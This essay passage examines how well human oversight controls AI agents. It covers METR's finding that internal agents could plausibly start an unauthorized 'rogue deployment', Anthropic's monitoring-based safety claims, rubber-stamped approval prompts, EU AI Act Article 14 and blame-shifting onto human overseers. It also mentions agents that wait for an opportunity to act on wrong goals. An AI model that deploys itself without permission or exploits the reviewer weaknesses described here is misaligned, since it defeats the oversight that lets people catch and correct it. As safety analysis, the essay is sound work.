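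In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR considered whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity. Its evidence included the work of an embedded tester who looked for weaknesses in the safeguards. Such testing can reveal failures that a review of documents would miss.

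Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its safety argument into numbered claims, which makes the role of human oversight easier to see. One claim is that catastrophic harm from known misalignment, meaning known ways a model acts against its developers' intentions, is "likely to be mitigated". The report calls mitigation only "somewhat likely" for undiscovered misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere.

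For reversible threats, Anthropic reasons that a harmful model would probably make many attempts, many of them where a monitor could see them, and that the company would detect at least one and then limit the damage. This argument depends on repeated attempts, so it is much less reassuring about a model that needs only one, and Anthropic treats irreversible threats in a separate claim. The report lists human review of pull requests among the measures that can block an action, along with sandboxes and classifiers. It also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, which can find errors in the reasoning but is hardly independent.

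At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. It said it was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Both measures address actions that never reach a reviewer, so they aren't evidence of how well reviewers judge the actions they see.

METR also reviewed the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions. On these terms, outside reviewers can find gaps in an argument and compare its claims with the evidence it presents, but they can't find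 out whether code reviewers read the code. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced deeper access for independent evaluators.

### Strain on approval of every action

In a report on agents that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that long chains of actions make it "impossible for humans to approve each action" and that such oversight "is already showing strain". They cite Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity, which both told a US government consultation that users get used to confirmation prompts and start to approve without scrutiny. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

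These companies sell agents and benefit when customers let the agents run with fewer interruptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But the experiments with planted actions support the same conclusion.

Bengio and colleagues recommend requiring human decisions only at defined points, chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They cite a Singapore government framework that would require approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and actions beyond limits set by the user. They also recommend graduated autonomy, in which people relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable.

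Graduated autonomy has a weakness if the evidence that an agent is reliable comes from approvals. Suppose 2 percent of an agent's actions are dangerous and its reviewers catch 14 percent of those. After 1,000 actions, the log contains about three justified refusals and 17 dangerous actions that somebody approved. Judged by the number of refusals, the agent looks about seven times as safe as it is, and worse reviewers would make it seem ready for more autonomy sooner. The company should therefore base decisions about autonomy on outcomes or on a separate audit by people with a known catch rate. Even an accurate audit leaves open how many errors are acceptable, as the use of Lavender's 90 percent result shows.

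The companion report also explicitly limits its controls to agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused. The controls don't address an agent that works exactly as engineered but pursues the wrong goals. A company that follows all ten of the report's principles would still need a separate argument about agents that wait for an opportunity to act on such goals.

### What Article 14 requires

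The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, to "disregard, override or reverse the output", and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Whether a coding agent is high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for, and being able to run commands doesn't by itself make it so.

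Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. Awareness is a modest goal, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. A warning in the manual would make overseers more aware, but it wouldn't show that they catch more errors. The article doesn't set a minimum catch rate, and a provider that wants evidence of effective oversight would have to go further and test people using the system.

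The rule is stricter for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Separate checks reduce the risk that the second person trusts the first, but both will probably look at the same two photographs, so they may still make the same mistake.

Companies originally had to comply with Article 14 by August 2, 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and by August 2, 2027 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. In May 2026, negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed to postpone these deadlines to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

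### Reassurance and blame

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requirements like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that most depend on people doing things that research suggests they can't do reliably, such as recognizing when an algorithm is wrong. Because the requirement still reassures the public, an agency can adopt a flawed system without having to defend it on its merits, and can blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

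Green wants the agency to bear the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification, and the agency should need democratic approval to go ahead.

The claim about legitimacy is hard to test because nobody knows whether an agency without the option of human oversight would have dropped the algorithm or used it with no human involved. The setting also differs, because Green examines decisions about people who have little say in them, such as applicants for benefits, while a developer at a permission prompt often bears the loss from a bad approval. But the demand for evidence applies equally to AI agents. A company that says "a human approves every consequential action" should have to show what those humans catch.

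When an automated system fails, the person closest to it can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A light on their control panel had gone out, which made an important valve seem closed when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

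A developer who approves `cargo build` can end up in the same position. If an outside package turns out to be malicious, the log has the developer's name next to the command but doesn't mention the script, which the prompt didn't show either. The six requirements of the approval claim are therefore also a reasonable test of whether blame is fair. Someone who couldn't see the danger, had no time to look for it or wasn't free to refuse shouldn't bear most of the responsibility.

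Companies still have a reason to ask people for approval even if those people never catch an error, because some approvals express consent. When an agent asks before it spends $400 or emails a colleague, the user is the one entitled to decide. Even if a classifier could predict the user's answer perfectly, the agent would still not have permission. Consent requires the prompt to show what the user is agreeing to, but the user doesn't need to be good at finding rare faults.

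Approval can also make someone accountable. A named approver who had the necessary information and authority can explain the decision later, and people who expect to explain a decision have a reason to take it seriously. The record should therefore include what the prompt showed and how many other requests the approver was handling.

Approval may deter deliberate misuse as well. Suppose an employee considers using an agent to copy customer records, and a colleague has to approve the transfer. If the colleague catches such requests with probability c, the attempt is a bad bet when

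c × penalty > (1 − c) × gain.

At a catch rate of 60 percent, a penalty of two-thirds of the gain is enough to deter an employee. At 14 percent, the penalty has to be more than six times the gain, and losing a job might well be that severe. An imperfect reviewer can therefore still discourage an employee who has a lot to lose. The threat of a penalty does not prevent an agent's honest mistakes, so the company needs reviewers who notice them.
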